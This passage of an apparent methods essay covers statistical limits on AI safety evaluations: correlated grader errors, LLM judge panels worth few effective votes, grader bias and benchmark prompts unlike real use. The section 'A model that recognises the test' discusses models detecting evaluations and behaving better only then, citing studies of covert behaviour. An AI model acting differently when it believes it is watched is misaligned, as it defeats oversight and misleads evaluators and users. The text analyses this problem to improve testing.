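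Repeating the evaluation helps only if the common cause changes between repetitions. Survey researchers have the same problem with interviewers, who can influence all the answers they collect. According to *The anchoring method*, an article in Statistics Canada's survey journal, this works like the design effect, with each interviewer's respondents as a family. *The anchoring method* argues that the correlation within these families may be impossible to estimate cleanly without random assignment of respondents to interviewers or very good background data. If one grader scores a whole AI evaluation, all the items form one family, and the ceiling on effective size is the reciprocal of the correlation within it. Evaluators are better placed to estimate this correlation because they can give the same stored responses to several graders.

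### A model that recognises the test

The model under test can also be a common cause. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a feature of the whole evaluation, such as its formatting, makes the model recognise a test and behave well on every item. Otherwise, the model fails each item independently with probability 0.1. The correlation between any two items is then about 0.022, close to the value in the example above, and the ceiling on effective size is 46.

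The chance of a clean run is at least 20 percent, even if the model would fail every item when it doesn't recognise the test. So a clean run of any length cannot give a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

Kaur reaches a similar conclusion from information theory. If a model infers that it is being tested and then adopts one policy for the whole test, the results can carry no more information about its safety than that policy does. Adding other tests doesn't raise this limit if the model follows the same policy in all of them.

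The evidence that models behave this way is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, and inserting reasoning about being tested reduced it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews a wider set of studies. In one, the effect of changing test awareness differed in size and direction between models. In another, adding or removing explicit statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A model may also behave more safely because of what it learned about evaluations in training, without mentioning a test, so evaluators can't rule out the problem by reading its reasoning.

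If the model recognises every test, its results can differ from its behaviour in use even when they are perfectly consistent from one run to the next, so r₀ is no longer the problem.

### Nine graders and two votes

Evaluators often replace a single grader with a panel of language models, hoping the graders' mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The task was to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the most common label as correct.

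The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By Kish's formula, the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1 percent of those, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94 percent. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's error pattern, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between actual and simulated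 accuracy across four data sets.

Choosing judges from different developers didn't make their errors independent. Each of the three most correlated pairs came from two different developers, and a panel with one judge from each of the seven developers was worth only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Human panels did better, with ten labels worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Kohli's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, so evaluators should measure the correlation again for their own graders.

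The 2.18 is a count of graders, so it can't replace the count of items. Kohli measured whether judges err on the same items, while r₀ depends on how much graders differ in overall strictness. Kohli's result still shows that a large panel of models may remove much less shared error than its size suggests.

Repeated ratings from one model add even less, and the same ceiling limits them in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. For the model whose ratings were least correlated under the standard prompt of the VerifyBench benchmark, ten ratings were worth 1.81 independent ones, twenty would be worth 1.89 and an unlimited number 1.99. In the paper's simulation of a grader that is right 86 percent of the time, a majority vote over ten independent ratings was right 99.6 percent of the time, but when the ratings had a correlation of 0.9, the vote was no better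 than a single rating.

### Grader error as bias

A grader's errors can also move the expected failure rate. If the grader detects a share TPR of true failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of acceptable responses, the expected observed rate is

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Suppose the developer's grader detects 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of acceptable responses. A true failure rate of 10 percent is then measured as 10.8 percent, which is a minor error. But a true rate of 1 percent is measured as 2.9 percent, and a model that never fails appears to fail 2 percent of the time. Running more prompts reduces the random error in these figures but does not correct the grader's bias.

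Grader errors can also distort comparisons between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time and the grader is 80 percent accurate on each. The grader's mistakes are mostly missed failures for one model and mostly false alarms for the other, so the observed failure rates average 46 and 60 percent. Something similar has happened in practice, when graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one.

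A developer can correct the rate by subtracting FPR from it and dividing by TPR − FPR. This requires estimating both error rates separately for each model, using responses that people have checked. Agreement between repeated ratings is a poor substitute for these checks. On VerifyBench and a harder companion set, a statistical model that treated repeated ratings as independent underestimated the grader's total error rate (the sum of its false acceptance and false rejection rates) in all 42 settings, because it counted consistent answers as correct. The median shortfall was 31 points. The beta-binomial model had a median error of 13 points.

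### Prompts unlike the ones users send

Even with perfect grading, a test can't show how a model will respond to prompts it doesn't include. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from users of a public chat service. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embeddings, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 to the user queries. By other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries.

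These distances show only that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use, and their designers never meant them to. Most of the queries were harmless, so a benchmark could be far from them but close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

Kaur's more general argument doesn't depend on any measure of distance. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request and never on any other, and that this kind makes up one in 10,000 of the test pool but 99 percent of real use. The model's failure rate is then 0.01 percent in the pool and 99 percent in use. A run of 500 prompts from the pool would have about a 95 percent chance of being clean, and an evaluator couldn't infer the rate in use from it without an assumption linking the two rates. For example, if no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the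 pool, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the pool's rate. The developer's clean-run bound of 3.8 percent would then become 38 percent.

A large survey sample can help very little. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, used data from the 2016 US election to show that a slightly biased sample of about two million people can be only about as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of vaccine uptake in India with government records. The survey with a median sample of 25,000 was off by 37 percent on average, and the one with 2,700 by 14 percent.

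Such comparisons use an effective size that includes bias. *Missing data as data* defines it as the size of a simple random sample with the same mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. If b is the bias of the developer's failure rate, this count is

n_e = p(1 − p) / (V + b²).

A bias of 5 points would lower the count from 31.8 to about 17, and no number of prompts could raise it above 36. The formula needs a value for b, which Meng could get by comparing the survey with an election result, and the Indian study could get from official records. A developer who knew the bias of a failure rate could subtract it, so before deployment the formula is mostly useful for estimating how much a plausible bias would lower the count.

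### What the count still measures

People who favour a single count can reply that these problems affect every sampling method. A clustered standard error from one evaluation also leaves out a cause common to all its items, and a list of attack kinds doesn't show whether the grader scored them correctly. Pollsters publish margins of error that cover only sampling error, even though the people who answered may not be representative. In genetics, effective size similarly describes drift, while migration and mutation need their own models. Selection does affect effective size, but it does so by changing how reproductive success is distributed among individuals, as *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size* explains. On this view, 31.8 is still the right count for estimating how far the failure rate would vary between samples of templates.

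This is a good defence against complaints about bias, because the count was not meant to measure bias. It is weaker for r₀, because a common cause adds variance, which the count is supposed to include. The figure of 31.8 can be defended by assuming that every repetition would use the same grader, just as the count of 714 assumed the same ten templates, but it then applies to the rate at which that grader flags responses. For the rate of actual harm, it is too high by an unknown amount.

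The developer can roughly estimate that amount without running the model again, by having other graders score the same 500 responses. If three graders reported failure rates of 7, 10 and 13 percent, the variance between them would be 0.0009. Dividing by p(1 − p), or 0.09, gives an r₀ of 0.01, so no evaluation scored by just one of them could count as more than 100 independent items. Three graders are too few for a precise estimate, and if they are language models, they may share mistakes, which the variance between them doesn't include.
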